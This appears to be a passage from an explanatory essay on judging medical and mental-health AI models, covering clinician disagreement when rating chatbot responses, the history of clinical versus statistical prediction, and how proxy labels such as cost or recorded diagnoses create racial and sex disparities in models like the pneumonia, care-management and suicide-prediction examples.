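It is less certain how strictly HHS will enforce the rule. As the 2025 deadline approached, the American College of Radiology noted that HHS had removed several online compliance guides and was undergoing a major reorganisation. In July 2026, HHS ended liability for disparate impact under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates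 Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, the change took effect immediately, without a public comment period.

The July rule did not repeal section 92.210. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so the change could make section 92.210 harder to enforce against AI models. When a model learns a harmful racial difference from old records, usually nobody intended it.

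## The view that expert clinicians decide

People who defer to clinicians count a learned difference as expertise if qualified clinicians, knowing the facts of the case, would endorse it. Rheumatologists suspect lupus sooner in women than in men, so on this view a model is right to do the same. A model that treats a woman's chest pain as less urgent than a man's is making an error if cardiologists who read the case disagree.

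This view spares developers from waiting years for outcomes, finding a causal mechanism or deciding in advance which traits a model may use, because they expect the clinician to account for these things. It is especially tempting in mental health, where there is usually no blood test or scan.

But whatever caused the model's mistake may also lead a clinician to approve it. In the invented example, a psychiatrist with long experience of both groups would stand by the 59% for Group B whether or not the illness is more common there. If her colleagues have overdiagnosed it for years, many of the Group B patients she remembers as having the illness never had it. Anyone who wants clinicians to decide therefore needs an independent reason to trust their judgment, and psychologists have been looking for one since the 1950s.

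### How developers use clinicians' ratings

Developers often train chatbots on human ratings. People rate a sample of responses, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the chatbot until its responses get high predicted ratings. The raters can be ordinary users, but for medical and psychological questions they are often clinicians, whose ratings developers also use to test the finished model.

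OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test of this kind, developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. The company's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with an earlier update by writing ideal responses, rating the models' responses or giving advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses about serious mental health problems and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. Clinicians who judged the same response agreed on whether it was desirable 71% to 77% of the time.

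Doctors who grade answers about general medicine agree about as often. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements that 186 physicians made for HealthBench, another of OpenAI's tests. Each physician decided whether a response met a stated criterion, such as asking for missing information. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

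These figures measure how often clinicians agree with each other. To find out how often they are right, researchers have to compare the clinicians' predictions with what later happened to the patients.

### Clinicians against formulas

In his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared predictions by clinicians or counsellors with those of a simple statistical rule. The predictions were about outcomes that researchers could check later, such as whether a student would do well or a prisoner on parole would reoffend. In all but one of the studies, the rule did at least about as well as the experts.

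In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies from medicine and psychology. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%, while the rest were roughly ties. Experienced clinicians did no better against the formulas than inexperienced ones. Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview with the patient, although many of them regard the interview as their main advantage.

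Much of a formula's advantage comes from consistency. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinical psychologists who had used personality test scores to judge whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, he fitted a formula that predicted their judgements from the scores. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they modelled, because they weighted the scores more consistently.

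Goldberg's result is encouraging for developers who train models on clinicians' ratings, since a model can be more accurate than the clinicians by leaving out their inconsistency. But it will reproduce whatever they do consistently, including a habit of rating Black patients as more disturbed than other patients with the same symptoms. Goldberg also had to check the psychologists' accuracy against the hospitals' diagnoses, which were themselves other clinicians' judgments.

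The research as a whole supports the accuracy view where outcomes are available. If a formula that uses a patient's age predicts relapse better than psychiatrists do, their disapproval is weak evidence against the formula.

### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that an expert should sometimes overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, based on facts such as his age and personality. If his doctor then reports that the professor has just broken his leg, it would be unreasonable to keep the 90% estimate.

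Clinicians come across similar facts. A depression questionnaire asks about tiredness and appetite, and a patient having chemotherapy may score high on both because of the treatment. Sometimes such a fact makes a group difference irrelevant to a particular patient. A model might give a middle-aged man a raised risk of alcohol dependence because the condition is more common in men, when his doctor knows that he has abstained from alcohol all his life for religious reasons.

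Meehl also warned that clinicians see broken-leg exceptions where there are none. Suppose a rule correctly predicts whether patients will return to hospital in 70 of 100 cases. A clinician who reverses 20 of its predictions at random will, on average, spoil 14 correct ones and fix 6 wrong ones, leaving 62 correct. Her changes help only if the rule was wrong in more than half of the cases she picks, although it is wrong in only 30% overall. Knowing about a broken leg easily meets that standard because the fact is certain and its effect is obvious, but an impression that a patient is motivated probably doesn't.

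This is a good argument for letting clinicians overrule a model about one patient, but a much weaker one for giving them authority over differences between groups. The formula fails on a broken leg because the event is too rare to appear in the data. A group difference recurs in thousands of patients, so a formula fitted to accurate labels can estimate it better than anyone can from memory.

### When to trust intuition

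The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started from opposite opinions of experts. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, and Klein had studied firefighters who made good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough that the cues the expert notices are reliably linked to what happens next, and if the expert has had the chance to learn those links through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They added that an expert's confidence is a poor sign of accuracy, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

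Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions when they recognise an infection before the test results arrive. Infected babies change in fairly regular ways, and the nurses soon learn whether they were right.

Psychotherapy only partly meets these conditions. A therapist who says something clumsy can see at once that the patient has withdrawn, and over the years can learn to choose better words. But as Kahneman later pointed out, therapists seldom find out whether a patient is well two years on, and when they do, they can't tell how much of the change was due to them. Simon Goldberg and colleagues (2016) followed 170 therapists who had treated 6,591 patients, and found that on average the therapists' results got very slightly worse with experience.

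Suicide-risk assessment fails both conditions. Suppose a psychiatrist assesses 500 patients a year, and 1 in 1,000 of them dies by suicide within a year of being assessed. She will have one such death every two years on average, or 15 in a 30-year career. Her feedback is also ambiguous. If she judges a man to be in danger, admits him to hospital and he lives, she can't know whether she saved him or was mistaken about the danger. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide only marginally better than chance.

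This psychiatrist may know that men die by suicide more often than women in most countries, but she learned it from national statistics. She could hardly have learned it from fifteen deaths, and she could learn even less from them about smaller groups. When she approves of a model that has learned the same difference, she adds almost nothing to the statistics, which the developers could have consulted themselves. She is better able to judge whether a chatbot's reply to a desperate person is cold or confusing, because she has seen how people react to such words.

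### How far psychiatrists agree

Even without outcomes, researchers can check whether clinicians give the same answer about the same patient. If two psychiatrists contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, or the question has no single answer. Inter-rater reliability measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and the usual measure for diagnoses is kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

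A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two psychiatrists each diagnose depression in 20 of the same 100 patients. If they chose at random, they would both say yes to 4 patients and both say no to 64, so they would agree on 68. If they actually agree on 84, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

Under the formula, the same percentage agreement can give very different kappas, depending on how often clinicians judge responses undesirable. OpenAI describes its clinicians' reliability as fair, with agreement of 71% to 77%. If each clinician considered half of the responses undesirable, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each considered only a fifth undesirable, it would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

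Psychiatrists began to worry about the reliability of diagnosis in the 1960s, when American hospitals were diagnosing schizophrenia far more often than British ones. In a study published in 1971, Robert Kendell and colleagues showed videotaped interviews with eight patients to hundreds of psychiatrists in both countries. The two groups mostly agreed about patients with typical symptoms of schizophrenia. But for one patient, 69% of the Americans and only 2% of the British diagnosed schizophrenia. Most of the British diagnosed a personality disorder instead. Everyone had watched the same tape, so the difference came from the psychiatrists, and the Americans were using a much broader definition of schizophrenia. When one research team used a single method to diagnose patients in New York and London hospitals, most of the apparent difference between the cities disappeared.

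A model trained in New York at that time would have learned to diagnose this patient with schizophrenia, and most American experts would have agreed. Almost all British experts would have disagreed. Consulting more American psychiatrists would only have confirmed the American diagnosis, so anyone who holds that qualified clinicians should decide also has to specify which clinicians.

The American Psychiatric Association responded in 1980 by listing explicit criteria for each diagnosis in its manual, the DSM. Before the fifth edition came out in 2013, the association ran field trials in which two clinicians separately interviewed the same patient. According to Jafari and colleagues, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. Borgohain and Mariathas report that kappa fell below 0.20 for some of the 23 diagnoses in the trials and was only 0.28 for major depression.

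If each clinician diagnoses depression in 20 of 100 patients, a kappa of 0.28 means that the second clinician confirms only 8 or 9 of the first one's 20 cases, compared with the 4 expected by chance. Some of this disagreement is not the clinicians' fault, because the two interviews took place at different times and patients may have felt different or told a different story. But hospital records usually contain the diagnosis from one such interview, and a model trained on them learns that diagnosis as the correct answer.

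### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot responses

Jafari and colleagues tested whether psychiatrists agree any better when they grade chatbot responses. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and ADHD, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four language models answered each message, producing 360 responses.

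Three psychiatrists trained in the United States rated every response on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it. Before rating, they spent 90 minutes together going over the scales and practising on examples. Afterwards, each explained in an interview how they had made their decisions.

Agreement was poor on all eight factors. The table reports the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the responses. By convention, a value below 0.40 is poor.

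| Factor | Agreement | Mean, Rater A | Mean, Rater B | Mean, Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm (5 = none) | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm (5 = none) | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
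| Practical advice and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

This partly fits what Kahneman and Klein would predict. The psychiatrists agreed most about active listening, and clinicians get quick feedback on whether a patient feels heard. They agreed less about how likely a response was to cause harm, and clinicians rarely find out whether a response did. Empathy doesn't fit the prediction, because clinicians should get quick feedback on that too.

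Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed most where mistakes are most dangerous. On average, a psychiatrist's rating of a response to suicidal thoughts was 0.60 points away from the mean of the three ratings, compared with 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant but only about a seventh of a point. The psychiatrists disagreed slightly more about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations than about those concerning suicide.

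In the interviews, the psychiatrists described three different outlooks. Rater A put safety first and usually passed a response that would do no harm. Rater B judged whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe response a failure if it was so cold that the person would close the chat. Rater C stressed culture and thought a response that suits one community might be completely wrong for another.

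None of the ratings tested whether a model should treat groups differently, but the raters' outlooks would probably lead them to different answers. Rater C might well call a chatbot skilful if it changed its advice to suit the user's community, while Rater A's question gives no reason to prefer such advice to one harmless answer for everybody.

### Principle or error?

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because each applied a reasonable clinical philosophy. On their account, averaging the ratings produces a compromise that none of the psychiatrists believes in, and better instructions or longer discussion would not help because somebody would have to give up a defensible position.

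They are right that averaging can hide a conflict. In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), Jafari adds that it makes no difference whether there are 3, 10 or 1,000 experts. That is true of some problems, but more raters do make an average more reliable. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). For boundaries, where one rater's reliability is 0.087, the average's reliability is 0.22 with three raters, 0.49 with ten and 0.90 with a hundred. Another hundred psychiatrists would then produce almost the same averages. But American psychiatrists in 1971 would also have produced stable averages, so stability doesn't make the answer correct.

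There is stronger evidence that the raters disagreed than that their disagreement was principled. The main example is Boundaries, where they agreed least. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, and explained that a high grade required the chatbot to remind users that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Rater C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that Rater A gave a 4.

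The wording of the scale could have caused much of this disagreement. A score of 2 was for a response that had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 was for one that stated its role clearly and recommended professional care. A response that recommended seeing a doctor without mentioning that it came from an AI matched half of each description. Rater C seems to have based the score on the missing disclaimer, and Rater A on the recommendation. If the form had asked about the two separately, the raters might have agreed on both facts and disagreed only about how much the disclaimer matters.

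Jafari and colleagues also appear to have misread one of their scales. They cite Rater C's high scores for harm as proof of a consistent philosophy, in which chatbots are more dangerous and less helpful than the other psychiatrists think. But a harm score of 5 means no harm, so Rater C saw the least danger of the three. Someone could coherently think the responses were harmless but inadequate, though that isn't the philosophy Jafari and colleagues describe. If Rater C had confused the direction of the scale, the scores would be a mistake.

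Reliability can also be low because the responses being rated are too alike. Most of the harm ratings were near the top of the scale. If three psychiatrists all consider nearly every response safe but differ in how readily they give a 5, their intraclass correlation will be close to zero, even though they agree about safety, which is what a developer most needs to know.

The design has other limits. Jafari and colleagues chose the three psychiatrists for their different backgrounds, but only one person represents each outlook, so nobody can separate the outlook from that person's habits. The psychiatrists rated each response only once, so how often they would have contradicted themselves is unknown. They explained their reasoning after they had finished, and people can usually find a coherent philosophy for what they have already done. A later poll partly answers the objection about the small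 number of psychiatrists. Stanford HAI reports that the researchers asked more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference to judge responses and that the answers were almost evenly split, but it gives no counts.

The psychiatrists also saw only a single message and a single response. Rater B said that a rater has to imagine who is receiving the response, and that two raters may imagine different people. If so, they could disagree about the response even if they would agree about any actual patient. The HealthBench data give this some support. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when the medical question itself was uncertain. However, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying it would leave most of the disagreement.

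In HealthBench, a physician's general strictness accounted for 2.4% of the variation in judgements, and 82% was specific to the case. This suggests that doctors don't simply divide into strict and lenient groups. Their outlooks could still differ, because a doctor who is strict about some responses and lenient about others could be about as strict on average as other doctors.

The most important gap is that nobody knows what would have happened to the patients. A trial could test whether disclaimers drive lonely people away or push them towards real help by giving some users a chatbot with frequent disclaimers and others one without. Rater A or Rater C might turn out to be wrong about the effects, even if their philosophy is coherent. Some disagreement about values would remain, for instance over how many people a service may put off to protect one person from relying on it too much.

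### Agreement through stricter instructions

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley (2026) reports much better agreement on a similar task. Six clinicians used a form with 30 specific items to rate 90 simulated conversations, most of them with users at some risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, and all three gave the same rating 75% of the time. Their Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.77, compared with 0.15 overall for the three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues.

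The two tasks differed in several ways. Bentley's clinicians read conversations of up to 20 turns and chose between categories such as "best practice" and "high potential for harm". They all worked for one company, Spring Health, and received feedback on their consistency as they worked. Jafari and colleagues would object that, after so much training, the clinicians' choices measure conformity instead of independent judgement.

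The form also fixes in advance the answer to the question that divided Raters A and C. A chatbot that fails to remind users it is an AI is rated "suboptimal but low potential for harm", whatever the clinician thinks about disclaimers. So clinicians can apply a standard reliably once someone has chosen it, but much of the authority then belongs to whoever wrote the form. If a form included a mistaken instruction to expect more of some illness in one group, clinicians could agree closely and all be wrong.

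For questions that a form shouldn't settle, Jafari and colleagues propose that experts declare their outlook before rating, and that developers keep the ratings from each outlook separate. They also want a person to review cases where experts strongly disagree. These precautions are sensible even if some of the disagreement is error, because averaging the ratings would hide splits that a person could investigate.

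### What clinicians consider fair

Clinicians may have more authority over which mistakes matter than over which predictions are true. For *Fairness in AI-Based Mental Health*, Sogancioglu, Mosteiro and colleagues interviewed six psychiatrists and two clinical psychologists about two models that read clinical notes. One predicts whether a patient on a psychiatric ward will become violent within four weeks, and the other recognises signs of depression. The clinicians heard that staff might restrict or medicate a patient predicted to become violent, and that the depression model would only send an alert.

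They rated the importance of four kinds of equality between men and women. The table shows how many said a model should or must satisfy each one before clinics use it.

| Kind of equality | Violence model | Depression model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rate of false alarms | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Equal share of true cases detected | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Equal overall accuracy | 3 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Same answer if only the gender words change | 0 of 6 | 5 of 5 |

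For violence, the clinicians worried most about false alarms, because a patient could lose freedom or receive drugs unnecessarily. None of them considered it important that the model give the same answer when "he" is changed to "she", which is what a counterfactual audit tests. They regarded sex as relevant to violence, and most thought leaving out relevant facts about a patient would itself be unfair. When they had to choose between measures for depression, they most often chose detecting true cases equally well in both sexes.

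The interviews show how much fairness depends on what happens after a prediction, which a developer might not know without asking. But the clinicians' answers are not always consistent. Four of the five who discussed depression did not think it unfair for the model to use gender, but all five wanted its prediction to stay the same when gender words were changed. A model that uses those words will sometimes make a different prediction when they change.

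The clinicians' wishes for the violence model also conflict. Violence followed about 12% of men's admissions in the data and 8% of women's, and the original model gave false alarms for men more than twice as often as for women. The clinicians wanted equal false alarm rates, but they also said that missing more violent men would be unacceptable, because men's aggression is usually more physical. Raising the threshold for men would reduce their false alarms but miss more violent men. Unless the model improves, the only other way to equalise the rates is to give more false alarms for women.

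Sogancioglu and colleagues narrowed the gap between men and women by retraining the model with extra weight on under-represented combinations, such as women who became violent. Women's false alarm rate rose from 45% to 61% of men's, with no loss of overall performance. Another method came slightly closer to equality but made the model less accurate, a trade-off the clinicians had ruled out.

Seven of the eight clinicians worked in the Netherlands. Neither model was in use, so the clinicians were judging imagined consequences. Sogancioglu and colleagues recommend asking patients too. Staff are among the people violent patients attack, so they could rank the errors differently from a patient whom they might restrict or medicate because of a false alarm.

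## What the model should be trained to predict

An insurer and an emergency doctor may both want a model to estimate which patients with pneumonia will die. The insurer needs to know how many deaths to expect under the care hospitals already give, while the doctor needs to know which patients would be in danger if she sent them home. In the 1990s, several models learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. That difference is correct for the insurer's purpose but would dangerously mislead the doctor. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) considers the pneumonia model good for health insurers as it stands, but wants it repaired before anyone uses it to choose a treatment.

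### Asthma and pneumonia

Researchers found the asthma pattern during a US project in the mid-1990s that aimed to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit and which to treat at home. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.9%) died. On another of the project's datasets, a neural network had reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted findings. The project's researchers still decided not to try the neural network on patients.

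They changed their minds about it because of a less accurate program that produced readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The project's doctors thought this was probably a true pattern in the data. They considered asthma a serious danger, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma often seek help sooner.

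Some invented figures show how large the error can be. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma go to intensive care, where 5% die, and the other 100 get ordinary care, where 25% die. That makes 45 + 25 = 70 deaths, or 7%. Patients without asthma all get ordinary care, and 11% of them die. A model that predicts a 7% risk for patients with asthma and an 11% risk for those without is perfectly calibrated for each group. But if doctors relied on it and gave everyone with asthma ordinary care, about 250 of the 1,000 would die instead of 70.

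More records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the 7%. A better fit would not have helped either. The model that Caruana and colleagues built in 2015 had a higher AUC than logistic regression on the same patients (0.858 against 0.843), but it still learned that asthma lowers the risk. It also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk, and they suspect the same cause.

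The fault was discovered because someone could read the rule and the doctors knew how their hospitals treated asthma. It was then easy to fix, for instance by changing one weight in the logistic regression. The researchers gave up on the neural network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women also got more intensive treatment, for example, it might have learned that pregnancy is protective.

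Reading a model's rules is less likely to expose a false rule when everybody expects that rule. The asthma rule contradicted what every doctor knew. A rule that schizophrenia is more common in Black patients would have surprised few American psychiatrists, so they might have accepted it.

### Tal's argument

In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023), the philosopher Eran Tal argues that the pneumonia model is an example of a very common problem.

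1. What happens to a patient depends on the patient's condition and on the care the patient gets.
2. The care depends on the patient too. Doctors treat some people more aggressively, some people refuse treatment, and some groups can't get the same quality of care as others.
3. A recorded outcome therefore reflects the condition and the care together.
4. A clinician who is choosing a treatment wants to separate them. She wants to know how different patients would do if they all got the same care. When she is deciding whether to order a test, she wants to know what diagnosis the patient would get if everyone with those symptoms had a prompt and accurate examination.
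5. A model can therefore match every label and still not predict what the clinician wants to know. Its score on test data will make it look more useful than it is.

Tal calls this mismatch target specification bias. It differs from an error in the labels, because the pneumonia project had counted the deaths correctly. It can also affect diagnoses based on a good laboratory test. Doctors in the United States typically diagnose skin cancer at a later stage in Black patients, so a collection of biopsy results may include few early cancers from Black patients, even if every result is correct.

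More data from the same hospital would not reveal the problem, because the hospital would go on treating people in the same way. Tal adds that a different measure of fit would not reveal it either, nor would a general fairness rule that equalises some measure of performance across groups. To find the problem, someone has to know how the hospital treats its patients.

Tal argues that developers confuse the label with the target if they object that a model should match only the real world, not imaginary worlds where care is equal. Tal compares models with clocks. Physicists define the second by the behaviour of an undisturbed caesium atom. No laboratory has such an atom, so they estimate how far each atomic clock departs from the ideal and state the remaining uncertainty. Tal wants developers to report a model's accuracy in the same way.

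The comparison is useful but makes the task sound easier than it is. Physicists can change the density of the atoms in a clock to see how its frequency changes, but researchers can't ethically withhold intensive care from people with asthma to see how many die. In the invented example, 100 asthmatic patients got ordinary care, but in a real hospital they would probably have been the mildest cases, so their death rate wouldn't show how the others would have fared without intensive care. For many medical models, the margin of uncertainty would be wide and depend on assumptions that people could dispute.

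"Equal care" also has more than one meaning. If people with asthma come to hospital sooner, their pneumonia is less advanced when the doctor sees them. That is a good reason for a doctor to estimate a lower risk for a patient who has already arrived. But a health service that wants to know how dangerous pneumonia is for people with asthma should exclude the effect of arriving sooner. Tal accepts that a model's users have to decide what to hold equal, and that patients, doctors and insurers may decide differently.

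Accuracy and fairness therefore conflict less often than they seem to. Correcting the asthma prediction makes the model fit its labels less well, but it brings the prediction closer to what the doctor wants to know and gives hospital beds to the people who need them.

### Cost in place of illness

A label can also miss the target simply because it measures something else. Developers often choose such a label, called a proxy, because it is easy to get. Tal treats proxies separately because a better label can at least partly solve the problem. The pneumonia records contained no label that could have done this.

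The best-known case is an algorithm that helped US hospitals and insurers choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer extra appointments and dedicated nurses to people with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). The developers had trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Sick people cost more, and insurers already have the figures. But the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care.

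The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A quick look at the averages could have suggested that the algorithm favoured Black patients.

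| Average | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's score (percentile) | 50 | 52 |
| Cost of care | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Active chronic illnesses | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Black patients scored slightly higher and their care cost 12% more, but they had 58% more chronic illnesses. They also went to outpatient clinics less often and to emergency departments more often, as one would expect of people who have trouble getting routine care.

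*KAISEN* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing clinical models, notes that the algorithm's overall performance figures did not reveal the fault. More data or a better fit would not have exposed it either, because even a perfect forecast of costs ranks an untreated patient below an equally ill patient who gets treatment. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the scores with diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure from the patients' medical records, which the algorithm had not learned to predict.

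Those records can also miss undiagnosed illnesses in patients who rarely see a doctor, so the true difference in health could be larger than one illness. Even a perfect measure of illness would not quite match the hospital's goal, which was to help the patients who would benefit most from the programme. The hospital assumed that these were the sickest patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that this is an assumption about cause and effect, which can't be tested by predicting illness.

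An insurer setting next year's budget could be right to give a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill White patient, because it will probably spend less on the Black patient's care.

### Pain in place of radiologists' grades

In the pneumonia and care management cases, developers used an outcome as the label and should have thought harder about what produced that outcome. Labels from experts can also mislead. Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis, in which the joint deteriorates, on a scale that doctors developed decades ago in White British populations. The grades explain little of the pain that patients report, and even less of the difference in pain between Black patients and others.

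In 2021, US researchers tested a different label on data from 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. Black patients' pain was worse by 10.6 points on average, a large gap given the standard deviation of 16.2. Among patients with the same grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9% of it. Earlier studies had found similar results, and many researchers inferred that the rest of the gap came from outside the knee, for example from stress.

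The team trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays to predict the patient's reported pain rather than the radiologist's grade, then tested it on 11,320 X-rays of other patients. Among patients with the same network score, the gap fell to 6.1 points, so the score accounted for 43% of the original gap. The radiologist's grade accounted for 16% of the gap between patients with lower and higher incomes, while the network's score accounted for 32%.

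If the team had kept radiologists' grades as the label, more X-rays would not have led to this result. With more data, a network trained on those grades matches the radiologists more closely and learns to ignore whatever they ignore. Once the team changed the label, the choice of patients mattered a lot. Networks trained on a mixed group accounted for 4.9 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with 2.3 times for a network trained on the same number of X-rays, none of them from Black patients.

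This last result also helps with a problem that the earlier research on race in X-rays raises. If a network can recognise Black patients, it can predict more pain for them without finding anything wrong with the knee, and its score will seem to explain the gap. The team showed that the network predicted pain better than the grade within each racial group, so it had learned more than race, though it may still have used race. But a network that never saw a Black patient in training can't have learned that Black patients report more pain. That network explained about a fifth of the gap, 2.3 times the grade's 9%, which seems the safer estimate of how much of the gap comes from problems in the knee. The network trained on the mixed group explained more, which could reflect damage that is more common in Black patients, race itself, or both.

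The choice of label could affect who gets an operation. If surgeons used the network's score in place of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for a replacement would rise from 11% to 22%. On Tal's argument, a surgeon needs to know whether these additional patients would have less pain after surgery, and nobody has shown that they would.

### Labels for mental illness

In all three cases, researchers could check the label against something else, such as the doctors' account of intensive care, a blood test or an X-ray. Developers of mental-health models usually have to choose among labels that all depend on what patients tell people and what those people do about it. The table compares five of these labels.

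| Label | What must happen before it counts someone as ill | Whose illness it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded diagnosis | The person sees a clinician, who recognises the illness and records it | People who can't get care, and people whose symptoms clinicians overlook or explain away |
| Questionnaire score | The person gets the form, understands it and answers openly | People who never get the form, and people who hide their symptoms |
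| Hospital admission | Someone decides that the person needs a bed, and a bed is free | People who are ill at home, including those whose families look after them |
| Recorded suicide | The person dies, and an official rules the death a suicide | Nearly everyone with a mental illness, and people whose suicides pass as accidents |
| Treatment response | The person starts treatment, stays in it, and someone measures the result | People who go untreated or drop out |

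Each label can also include too many people. Clinicians can overdiagnose, some questionnaire items work differently in different groups, and police may take people from one group to hospital more readily than people from other groups. Treatment response has the same weakness as the pneumonia deaths. Many people with depression recover within months with or without treatment, so a record of improvement doesn't show that the treatment caused it.

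Developers sometimes combine several labels to miss fewer people. *Multidimensional Suicide Risk Assessment with Machine Learning using Electronic Health Records* (Scollar, Davaslioglu and colleagues, 2026) counts a patient as a case if the hospital's records contain a code for suicidal thoughts, a suicide attempt, earlier suicidal behaviour or intentional self-harm. The combined label still misses patients whom nobody asked, because each code requires a clinician to ask, get an honest answer and write it down. It also groups people who have thought about suicide with people who have attempted it, although a clinic might respond to them very differently.

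### Predicting suicide in different groups

Suicide looks like the most objective of the five labels. In *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in the Performance of Prediction Models for Death by Suicide*, Coley and colleagues (2021) trained two models to estimate the chance that a patient would die by suicide within 90 days of an outpatient mental health visit. The data covered nearly 14 million visits by 1.4 million patients in seven US health systems, and 768 patients died by suicide within 90 days of a visit. One model was a logistic regression, and the other was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can learn that a risk factor matters more in one group than in another. Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021) gives the AUC for each group.

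| Patients | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Hispanic | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Black | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Race not recorded | 0.64 | 0.68 |

According to Kaiser Permanente's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021), following up the 5% of visits that one model scored as highest risk would have identified nearly half of the suicides that followed visits by White patients, but only about 7% of those that followed visits by Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

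The low figure probably has different causes in different groups. The model ranked Black patients fairly well (AUC 0.78), but it missed most of the deaths because few of their visits reached the cut-off, which was the same for everyone. A lower cut-off for Black patients would find more of the deaths, but the clinic would also follow up many more people who were in no danger. Black Americans have a lower recorded suicide rate than White Americans, so somewhat lower scores could be correct. American Indian and Alaska Native patients have the highest suicide rate in the country, but the model could hardly tell which of them were at risk (AUC 0.60), so changing the cut-off would do little good.

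The estimates are also very uncertain. For Black patients, Coley and colleagues put the share of deaths found at 6.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 16.7%. Even the upper end is far below the figure for White patients, but the data don't support much more than that.

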